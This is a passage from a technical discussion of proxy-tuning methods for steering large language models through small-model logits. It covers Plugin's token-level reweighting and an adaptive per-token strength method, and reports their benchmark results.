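Results on labels and letters don't show whether training through the token-level rule also works for longer text. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, tried a similar method called Plugin. It multiplies the large model's probabilities by those of a small reweighting model r, normalizes at every token, and trains r through that product. Plugin has no small base model to divide by, so r replaces the whole ratio t/s.

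On CommonGen, which asks for sentences containing given words, Llama-3.1-8B alone had a BLEU score (overlap with reference texts, from 0 to 1) of 0.06. A small model trained alone scored 0.08, a weighted average of the two models' probabilities scored 0.18, and Plugin scored 0.27. In a human evaluation of 100 product descriptions, raters preferred Plugin's text 81% of the time over text from the same large model with three examples in its prompt.

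Normalizing at every token therefore doesn't prevent large gains on text of this length when training accounts for it. This is consistent with the finding of Hamidieh and colleagues that correcting the normalization barely changed the reward. Hiranandani and colleagues treat the large model as closed, so they have no directly tuned version to compare against and can't measure how large a shortfall remains.

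### A different strength at each token

Another remedy is to vary the strength of the log-ratio during generation, without retraining the small models. Fan and colleagues argue that a fixed strength can't suit every step, because some tokens depend on what the small model learned in tuning and others on the large model's general knowledge. At each token, their method tries values of the strength, α, from 0 to 2 and picks the one that moves the large base model about as far as tuning moved the small one. It measures both movements by KL divergence in each direction.

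With the 7B pair and the 13B base model, the adaptive method raised the average over five benchmarks from 44.4 for ordinary proxy-tuning to 46.1. Full direct tuning scored 47.8, so the method closed about half of the shortfall. The gain was largest on TriviaQA, from 52.8% to 57.1%, and it was only about 1 point on MMLU and half a point on TruthfulQA, where proxy-tuning had little left to gain. The adaptive method also did better than fixed strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Its extra search added about 5% to the running time.

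The whole-response theory applies a single strength to the entire log-ratio and gives no reason to change it from one token to the next. This rule varies the strength by token, which in effect creates a new reward during generation. The justification for the rule assumes that tuning would move both models equally far at every token. That can't always hold, because a large base model that already gives the right answer needs to move less.

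With the 1.1B pair, adaptive strengths recovered much of the accuracy lost with ordinary proxy-tuning. MMLU accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, and TruthfulQA accuracy from 31.5% to 37.1%. The large base model still scored higher without steering, at 51.3% and 46.1%. Choosing a better strength limits how much a weak pair can change the large model's predictions, but it can't make those changes favor the right answer.
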